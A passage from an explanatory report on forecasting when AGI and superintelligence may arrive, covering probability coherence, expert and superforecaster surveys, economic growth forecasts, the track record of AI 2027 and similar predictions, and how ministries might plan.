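Companies could also reveal how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and the computing that runs AI researchers. Chan and colleagues say economists need this breakdown to estimate *r* properly. Records of past experiments would show whether tests on small models still predict what happens in the largest ones. If they do, a short gap becomes more likely. If companies must test more and more ideas at full scale, a decade-long gap becomes more likely.

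A controlled trial would be a better way to measure how much AI speeds up research than another staff survey. A company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with its newest AI and teams with last year's, then compare how long each took to reach a working result. Researchers could also study how results change with the number of agents by giving the same problem to groups of ten, a thousand and a hundred thousand. If results stop improving at a thousand, cheap copies will do less to turn AGI into superintelligence than one would expect from the growth figures.

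The most direct sign would be software efficiency doubling at shorter and shorter intervals. This would be hard to interpret at first, because companies keep buying more chips and hiring more people, which would speed up progress even if *r* were below 1. Analysts would have to subtract those effects and then wait for more data. In the simple model, the first three doublings take about 16 months at *r* = 1.2 and about 22 months at *r* = 0.8. With noisy data, a government might need well over a year to tell a three-year process from a twelve-year one, and by then more than a third of the three-year process would be over.

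## Whether forecasts of AGI and of later years agree with each other

Even if a government cannot yet tell whether superintelligence would follow AGI by three years or twelve, it can check whether its own forecasts are consistent. Suppose one team in a ministry expects AGI by about 2030, while another has written a budget forecast to 2045 in which the economy grows much as it did before AI. Each forecast may look sensible to the team that made it, but together they imply that AGI will have little effect on growth for about fifteen years, an assumption nobody in the ministry has examined.

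Forecasts for different dates and events are coherent if together they obey the rules of probability. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since someone certain that AGI will never arrive can be coherent. But anyone can check coherence today, without waiting years to measure accuracy.

### Adding the gap to the date of AGI

The date of superintelligence is the date of AGI plus the gap. To find the chance that superintelligence arrives by some year *t*, a forecaster takes each year in which AGI might arrive, multiplies the chance of AGI in that year by the chance that the gap fits into the time left, and adds up the results:

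P(superintelligence by *t*) = Σ P(AGI in year *a*) × P(gap is at most *t* − *a* years, if AGI arrives in year *a*)

The sum covers every year *a* up to *t*. Each term multiplies a chance of AGI by a number no greater than 1, so the total cannot exceed the chance of AGI by year *t*.

A bettor could take money from anyone who breaks this rule. Suppose an official gives superintelligence a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2035, but AGI only 25 per cent. The bettor sells the official a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if superintelligence arrives by then, and buys one from the official for 25 cents that pays $1 if AGI does. The bettor keeps at least 5 cents, because the AGI ticket pays out whenever the superintelligence ticket does. But the definitions have to match. If "AGI" includes skilled work with a robot body and "superintelligence" covers only digital tasks, superintelligence could come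 first.

In an invented example, a planner gives AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving in 2028, 30 per cent in 2032 and 30 per cent after 2036. The planner also thinks the gap has a 50 per cent chance of being at most four years and a 70 per cent chance of being at most eight.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Years left until 2036 | Chance the gap is short enough | Superintelligence by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
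| 2028 | 40% | 8 | 70% | 28% |
| 2032 | 30% | 4 | 50% | 15% |
| After 2036 | 30% | None | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 43% |

The example also shows why a planner can't find the median date for superintelligence by adding the median gap to the median date for AGI. Adding the median gap of four years to the AGI median of 2032 gives 2036, but the chance of superintelligence by then is only 43 per cent, so its median date must be later. This happens because the wait for AGI and the gap after it could each be decades longer than their medians, but only a few years shorter.

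The planner used the same odds for the gap whenever AGI arrived. That may be wrong. AGI in 2028 would suggest that AI research is easier than people thought, so the next step might be easier too. If the planner raised the 70 per cent to 90 per cent for that case, the total would rise to 51 per cent.

A second planner accepts the same dates for AGI but gives superintelligence by 2036 only a 5 per cent chance. All of that 5 per cent has to come from the cases in which AGI arrives by 2032, which together have a 70 per cent chance. Dividing 5 by 70 gives about 7 per cent. So this planner believes that even if AGI arrives by 2032, there is about a 93 per cent chance that nobody will have built superintelligence by 2036, four or eight years after AGI.

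Someone could defend that view, for example because they expect slow experiments and scarce chips, or because they set a very high bar for superintelligence. But people may also give a low probability because the word sounds outlandish, without considering what that probability implies about the gap. A planner who keeps the 5 per cent should be able to explain why the gap is so likely to be long.

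### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known case of forecasts that seem to contradict each other. It gave 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the "full automation of labour". The survey was conducted in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation.

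Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the researchers expected full automation much later, as they had in both earlier rounds of the survey. For the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a 50 per cent chance of full automation within 122 years, or by 2138.

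| Survey | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Individual researchers were not necessarily inconsistent, because some participants answered the question about tasks and others the one about occupations, according to AI Impacts, which runs the surveys. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups probably held similar opinions, and something about the questions must have produced most of the difference.

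Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as a forecast of economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay. But the survey told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have ignored this instruction, which is one of several possible explanations Grace and colleagues list. People may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could account for much of the 69-year difference only if respondents otherwise expected a very severe disruption.

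The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them how many obstacles there are to automating every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation is right.

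Wording made a large difference even within the question about tasks. Half the respondents gave the years by which the chance of success would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half gave the chance of success within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A coherent forecaster's answers would match in either format, but answers in the first format put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, and answers in the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues gave the formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. The 2047 date therefore combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

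The surveyed researchers also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, which is three years longer than they expected it to take to outdo people at everything. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because human workers hardly ever solve such problems either. But they suggest that people don't consider the hardest tasks a broad milestone includes before forecasting when it will be reached.

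In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and got a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. Pooling is reasonable if the questions describe the same event and their wording pushed people's answers in opposite directions. If respondents thought the questions described different events, the 2073 date is not a forecast of either one.

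AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and published the results in 2026 under the headline *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Most of the respondents were academics without a company affiliation (Alexander, 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*), so commercial hype is a poor explanation for their views. They answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026. Earlier dates don't make the forecasts consistent with each other. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years closer and the date for occupations moved 48 years closer, but the two were still 69 years apart.

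### Surveys that asked about the gap

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an older survey that asked each respondent about both human-level AI and what would follow. The survey was sent in 2012 and 2013 to about 550 people, of whom 170 responded. Those invited were people from two groups of conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Like the later surveys, it used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but its definition was much less demanding. It required only a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

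The median respondent gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom then asked respondents to assume that such a machine existed and estimate the chance that another would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty.

If, as these answers suggest, the first machine has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, and superintelligence then has a 75 per cent chance of following within thirty years, the formula gives at least a 37.5 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2070. Cases in which the first machine arrives after 2040 but superintelligence still follows by 2070 would add to that. This is only a rough guide to what the respondents believed, because the product of two median answers may not match any one person's view.

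The overall figures also combine groups that disagreed widely. People at conferences on artificial general intelligence, who were unusually committed to the idea, gave a 90 per cent chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI. The most-cited authors gave a 50 per cent chance, and expected human-level AI ten years later than the conference-goers did. By the same arithmetic, the conference-goers' answers imply at least a 45 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2070, and the most-cited authors' answers imply at least a 25 per cent chance by 2080.

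Still, the second planner in the invented example is more sceptical than either group. If this planner thinks a gap of at most eight years is twice as likely as one of at most four, a forecast of only 5 per cent by 2036 requires giving the gap of at most eight years a chance of about 9 per cent. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave 10 per cent to a gap of at most two years.

Grace and colleagues asked a similar question about AI "vastly better than humans". In 2023 the median answers were a 10 per cent chance of such AI within two years of high-level machine intelligence and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. In 2016 they were 10 and 50 per cent. Between the two surveys, researchers' expected date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047, so their expected date for superintelligence should have moved closer by a similar amount.

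Planners can easily forget this second adjustment. If the first planner responds to new evidence by raising the chance of AGI in 2028 from 40 to 60 per cent and lowering the chance of each of the other two dates to 20 per cent, the chance of superintelligence by 2036 rises from 43 to 52 per cent. A ministry that brings its AGI date forward every year but leaves superintelligence at "some time after 2050" is lengthening its estimate of the gap between the two, probably without meaning to.

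A median date can also leave out the chance that the event never happens. Müller and Bostrom excluded "never" answers from their averages, and 16.5 per cent of respondents gave that answer when asked for the date by which they would be 90 per cent confident. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* handles this better by giving the chance of a milestone separately from its date. In spring 2026, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) gave an 80 per cent chance to AI that outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median year, assuming that it happens this century, was 2047. The chance that it happens by 2047 is therefore about 40 per cent (half of 80), but quoting the year alone would suggest 50.

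### AI progress and economic growth

Forecasts of the economy could also conflict with forecasts of AI. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the same people about both between October 2025 and February 2026, including 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, and 38 superforecasters. The researchers described three levels of AI progress by 2030 and asked how likely each was to be the closest to what actually happens. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in days or months, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory.

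On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance and the "moderate" scenario a 47 per cent chance. Even the moderate scenario has AI well beyond that of 2025. Yet their median forecast for American economic growth up to 2050 was 2.5 per cent a year, not far above the usual official forecasts. Even assuming rapid progress, they expected only 3.5 per cent.

These numbers look contradictory but are in fact coherent. An overall average must equal the average of the separate scenarios, weighted by their chances. If growth is 3.5 per cent in the rapid scenario, it has to be about 2.3 per cent in the others to give 2.5 overall, which is an entirely ordinary rate. (The rule applies strictly to averages and only roughly to medians.)

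The dispute is therefore about whether 3.5 per cent is a plausible growth rate for a world with such machines. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the economists' reasons. Earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, power stations and data centres take years to build, and ageing populations and trade wars could offset some of the gains. Some economists doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, which none has done.

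Those reasons are convincing for 2030, when the machines would be new, and Karger and colleagues had told respondents to allow for slow adoption. They are less convincing for 2050, because companies would have had twenty years to adopt the technology and AI twenty years to improve. Growth of 3.5 per cent in 2050 would mean either that superintelligence had not followed or that it had added little. The economists were far from certain, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent for 2050 in the rapid scenario.

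*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reaches very different numbers, using an economic model in which AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 per cent a year. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The extreme scenario describes work that AI actually does, whereas Karger and colleagues describe work that it could do, so the forecasts differ partly over how much AI is put to use.

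A model of this kind helps keep a forecaster's views of AI and the economy consistent, because it calculates the growth rate that a given view of AI implies. That growth rate is only as reliable as the model. A forecaster might accept the economists' 14 per cent chance of rapid progress but think it would bring 15 per cent growth. If growth would otherwise be 2.3 per cent, the average forecast is about 4.1 per cent. The median would still be near 2.3 per cent, so a finance ministry that looked only at medians would miss the higher average.

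Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run disagreements came mostly from how they expected highly capable AI to affect the economy, and less from when they expected it to arrive. Even if a government's advisers agreed on a date for AGI, most of their disagreement about 2050 would probably remain.

### What a forecast that ends at AGI can do

Forecasters can coherently stop at AGI, and many do because they think they have little useful to say about what follows. A forecast that stops in 2032 can help a government decide how soon to strengthen its computer networks or whether to train more inspectors, and people can check it within a few years. It also sets an upper limit on the chance of superintelligence by each year it covers. It supplies half of what the formula needs, and someone else can supply the other half.

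Problems arise when readers treat the end of a forecast as a prediction that nothing more will happen. A power station may run for forty years, and a pension promise to a young worker may last sixty, so officials who approve either have to assume something about the 2050s. If their AI forecast ends in 2032, they will usually assume that present conditions will continue after that. This assumption is also a forecast, and nobody has checked whether it is consistent with the expected date of AGI.

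A conditional question can supply the missing information without requiring anyone to predict a date for superintelligence. An agency could ask its forecasters, "If AGI arrives in 2030, how likely is superintelligence by 2034?" and repeat the question for other years. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because decision-makers want to know how their choices would change the odds. The agency could therefore ask for the same probability with and without a limit on new data centres. It should ask the same people all these questions and try more than one format, given how much the format changed the answers in 2023.

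### Detailed stories and their odds

Coherence can also make a forecast look more likely than it is. In a well-made scenario, each event follows from the ones before. But each added detail is another way for the scenario to be wrong, like each extra step in the argument for planning through to superintelligence. Even when the details support one another, the scenario can't be more likely than its least likely detail. Readers often judge a scenario more likely when it has more detail, because vivid details make it easier to imagine, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

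In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy, but writing a concrete scenario meant depicting "one of many possible futures". In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely single year can still have a low probability, say 15 per cent, so the title does not give the date by which they thought AGI more likely than not.

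Critics can make the reverse mistake of treating the fact that the exact events of *AI 2027* were very unlikely as strong evidence against superintelligence by the early 2030s. Superintelligence could arrive by then in many other ways. If a thousand mutually exclusive scenarios led to it, each with a one in 2,000 chance, it would be as likely as not. Scenarios are useful for checking whether a sequence of events is coherent and for working out what a government would need at each stage, but forecasts of broad outcomes are better for estimating the odds.

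Even a percentage attached to a scenario can mislead. The economists gave a 14 per cent chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest of three descriptions. That outcome includes worlds where AI falls short of the scenario in several respects. The chance that everything in the description comes true, including an AI that writes a prize-worthy book and negotiates the contract, must be lower. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the institute corrected a related problem in its report on the panel. The report had given 23 per cent as the probability of rapid progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted that 23 per cent of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description when the time came. A forecaster who felt sure that progress would end up halfway between "moderate" and "rapid" might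 predict an even split among the panel while giving the full rapid scenario no chance.

A plan that covers only AGI also assumes a particular scenario, although this is rarely obvious. It assumes that AI progress levels off after AGI and stays level for as long as the plan runs, which is less likely the longer the plan is.

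## How accurate near-term and long-range forecasts have been

Forecasters can agree and all be wrong, so planners also need to know how accurate past forecasts have been. Many questions about AI one to three years ahead now have answers, but questions about AGI don't yet, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. We would have good reason to trust a forecaster's percentages if about thirty of a hundred events they called 30 per cent likely had happened, but nobody has a record like that for AGI or superintelligence.

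### Three years ahead

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the next few years well hold distinctive views about the distant future. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

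Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests, and to AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
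| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on general progress in language models, so they were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' figures, and one in 500 based on the experts'.

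The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

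Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's but still didn't beat the trend line. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Even so, anyone forecasting AI two years ahead should probably start from the trend and depart from it only with good reason.

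### One year ahead

Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, who predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. They were far more bullish than most, with half expecting AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40 per cent, and the best score was 40.7. Their forecasts were a little too high on a test of fixing software bugs (88 per cent forecast, 80.9 actual) and much too low on a cybersecurity test (62 against 82).

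The forecasters were less accurate about AI's wider effects than about its benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains some of the error, but tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion. They gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for the risk of biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Forecasters can extrapolate from long series of past benchmark scores, but they have much less data on AI's wider effects. Forecasts of these effects matter more to planners, because policy deals mostly with them.

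Experts continued to underestimate AI progress in 2026. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast AI's time horizon at the end of the year, using METR's measure of the length of software task that AI can complete with 80 per cent success. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, 18 minutes short of the median forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

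### People against machines

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a regular contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the bots lost. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the summer gap was far too small to show that the professionals were really better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the ten best.

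Other comparisons also indicate that the gap has nearly closed. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind a year later. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) shows a bot leading the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, on 20 August.

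Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, says that language models have not matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, which lasted until mid-2025 but had almost disappeared by spring 2026. Its better point is that all these contests use short-term questions. A ministry could reasonably use bots to track hundreds of indicators over the next few months, but the bots' scores are no evidence that they can forecast 2045.

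### Twenty-five years ahead

The best evidence on much longer forecasts comes from world politics. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and Chen, 2023) uses forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that national borders would shift, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer horizons on subjects where specialists had no advantage even at short range. This suggests that expertise can improve forecasts even decades ahead in some fields.

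AGI is much harder to forecast than borders or the spread of nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues chose those subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a fair chance. Most borders stay where they are for 25 years, so someone who always predicts "no change" will usually be right. Nuclear forecasters could also study how long earlier countries took to build a bomb and what signs they gave. Nobody has built an AGI, and it will arrive for the first time only once, so forecasters can't average their mistakes over dozens of cases. AI may also speed up the research that leads to AGI, whereas an unfinished bomb does not speed up nuclear research.

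Long-range forecasts of AI have also failed by expecting progress too soon, the opposite of the tournament's error. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. A planner therefore can't correct today's forecasts by always moving them earlier.

### How the dates for AGI have moved

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* opened in August 2020 and has become one of the best-known running forecasts of AGI. To qualify, a system must have some skill with robots, among other conditions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the crowd first estimated that such a system was about 50 years away, which would mean about 2070. The table gives four later estimates, the third from a copy saved by the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI.

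| When | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |

Metaculus's forecast date for AGI moved nearly 40 years earlier by the end of 2024, and has since moved back and forth between 2030 and 2033. Metaculus also asks about a weaker AGI, a single system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy, from school mathematics to a complicated video game. In 2023, The Decoder reported that the median forecast for this weaker AGI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 passed without the announcement of such a system, and the median is now September 2027. One miss proves little, since even a perfect forecaster's median date has a 50 per cent chance of passing before the event.

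Metaculus forecasters expect the first superintelligence 28 months after the weaker AGI, with a middle range of 8 to 117 months. Counting 28 months from September 2027, their forecast date for the weaker AGI, gives January 2030, which is ten months before they expect the stronger AGI. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because medians can't simply be added, the stronger AGI needs robotics, and only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,900 for the stronger AGI. Using all three forecasts would still make a government's plan confusing.

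The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates for its broader milestone, AI that outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The milestone is reached when most of the panel agrees that an AI on the market outperforms these professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If this happens before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts put the chance of it happening before 2100 at 80 per cent, which implies an overall chance of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065.

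The demanding definition must explain part of the twenty-year difference from Metaculus, and the choice of forecasters may explain some of the rest. The superforecasters were much more sceptical than the experts in 2022, but they now expect this milestone slightly sooner.

### *AI 2027* as a test case

Most forecasts of superintelligence make only claims that cannot be checked for years. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is an exception because it describes AI progress in detail from mid-2025 onwards. In the scenario, AI takes over coding in early 2027, and superintelligence follows within months. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since compared the scenario with events, first in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and again in August 2026.

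| Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on a software-repair test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company 3–9 months ahead of its US rivals | 0–2 months |
| Chinese models about six months behind | Four to seven months |
| China brings its AI projects together by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

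The scenario also accurately described the AI agents of 2025 as impressive but unreliable assistants that were starting to change programming. Its authors called the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. They said their largest error was expecting AI to get much more public attention than it did. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review also overestimated this.

The AI Futures Project calculated that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In August 2026 it put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent. The increase does not prove that progress sped up, because the project had meanwhile dropped some predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which AI had fallen behind. The 2025 result also depends on the method. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of them are about computing power, so the project preferred to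 average by category.

At 65 per cent of the pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the forecasters put it at mid-2028 to mid-2030. This assumes that one multiplier applies to the whole scenario. Events so far have tested the forecast of steady progress by companies with modest help from AI, but not the scenario's boldest claim, that automated research would take AI from expert coder to superintelligence within a year.

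Another forecast of AGI by 2027 has a similarly mixed record. The forum scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name and finds three of its major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided. The wrong prediction was that freely available AI models would fade. Like *AI 2027*'s errors about China and public attention, it concerned how people would respond to AI. Plans that extend to superintelligence depend heavily on such responses, especially those of governments.

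### Revisions and criticisms

The AI 2027 authors moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. Some newspapers treated the first change as an embarrassing retreat. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, the authors replied in January 2026 that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder when the scenario came out. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the scenario's timeline forecast, expected a superhuman coder to take about three times as long as the other authors did.

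The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in April 2026. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder went from early 2032 to mid-2030, a change about as large as Kokotajlo's. Both now thought that the length of task AI could complete was doubling faster, every four months in Kokotajlo's estimate instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his bar for the Automated Coder from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. This may be sensible, but he based it on his impression of one new Anthropic model rather than on a measurement. At four months a doubling, the lower bar alone brings the date forward by about six months.

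Forecasts based on task length have two weak points, both of which the AI 2027 team now concedes. Nobody knows what length of task would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers. People also disagree about whether the length of task AI can complete will double faster over time, which can change the forecast enormously. If the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, growth is hyperbolic, and the curve reaches superhuman coding within four years almost regardless of the task length AI starts from. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a physicist who blogs as titotal, made this objection.

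One of the project's graphs also showed the wrong curve for task length. AI progressed at 66 per cent of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the underlying model. Even that run would be hard to keep up with, since it reaches tasks of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Task length would have to double about every six weeks from the three hours that METR measured in May.

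In August the authors added two other ways to date the Automated Coder, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards the answers they expected. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts also remain far apart. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed this out, Lifland agreed that it was "somewhat concerning". They share a model and most of their data, so their disagreement comes largely from judgement.

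### How much movement to expect

The Metaculus median for AGI moved by about three years between February 2025 and February 2026, and by more than two years in the following months. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder each moved by about a year and a half in one quarter. A planner should therefore expect the dates in leading AGI forecasts to change by two or three years in a typical year.

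The direction of a revision is harder to predict, as it should be in a good forecast. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2030 is 40 per cent today, and next year's news is equally likely to be encouraging or disappointing. If encouraging news would raise the figure to 60 per cent, disappointing news must lower it to 20 per cent, because the two possible figures must average 40. Forecasters who expect the figure to rise should raise it now.

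The early record was poor by this standard, since dates kept moving in the same direction for years. The more recent record is better. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) follows individual forecasters with good records because, as it points out, a crowd's median can move just because different people have joined. It finds that these forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, all but one of those who changed their dates moved them later, and from January to April 2026, everyone who changed their dates moved them earlier.

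Forecast dates can also move later without any news about AI. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it appears, the median date moves back a year for every year that passes without it. A dramatic headline may also describe no change in forecasts. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts' view that superintelligence may arrive "as soon as next year". That is the early end of a range and doesn't indicate the most likely date.

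Forecast ranges have been much more stable than median forecasts. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50 per cent chance that AGI would arrive between July 2027 and April 2043. Every median in the table above falls inside that range. A ministry that had planned for the whole range instead of for 2032 would have avoided changing its date three times and would have had little to revise since.

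### Whether near-term skill carries over

In the tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so planners can't settle long-range questions simply by following the best short-run forecasters. Only 38 questions had resolved, many of them unrelated to AI, so the accuracy scores are a rough measure of skill and could hide a weak link. But Epoch AI found much the same in its survey, where people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later scored about equally well.

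One reason is that people can agree about the next benchmark score but disagree about what it means, as Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, do. Erdil thinks AGI is decades away, mainly because he doubts that high benchmark scores bring it much closer, rather than because he expects the scores to rise slowly. If both had predicted 40 per cent on FrontierMath, the actual 40.7 would have given nobody a reason to prefer one view over the other. It would be more useful to ask questions on which the two views predict different answers, such as whether AI will be running open-ended research projects by 2028.

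Near-term results are still some evidence about a long-range forecast when they bear directly on it. In 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9 per cent. Since the superforecasters underestimated AI progress over the first three years by more than the experts had, their 1 per cent deserves less trust than their general reputation suggests. The question resolves in 2030 with the tournament's next batch, the first to test its AI forecasts eight years ahead. Metaculus's current median forecast for the arrival of AGI is also around that date.

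## Which decisions change when superintelligence is left out

The best-known forecasts of AGI can shift by two or three years within a single year, so a government can't wait for a firm date for superintelligence before it makes decisions. Some of those decisions would be the same whether or not superintelligence soon follows AGI, but others depend entirely on whether it does.

### Three choices for one ministry

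Suppose a ministry expects AGI soon and is considering three measures. It could retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. It could build a verification system, with the equipment and staff to check whether other countries are keeping to limits on advanced AI. Or it could fund a race to reach AGI before its rivals.

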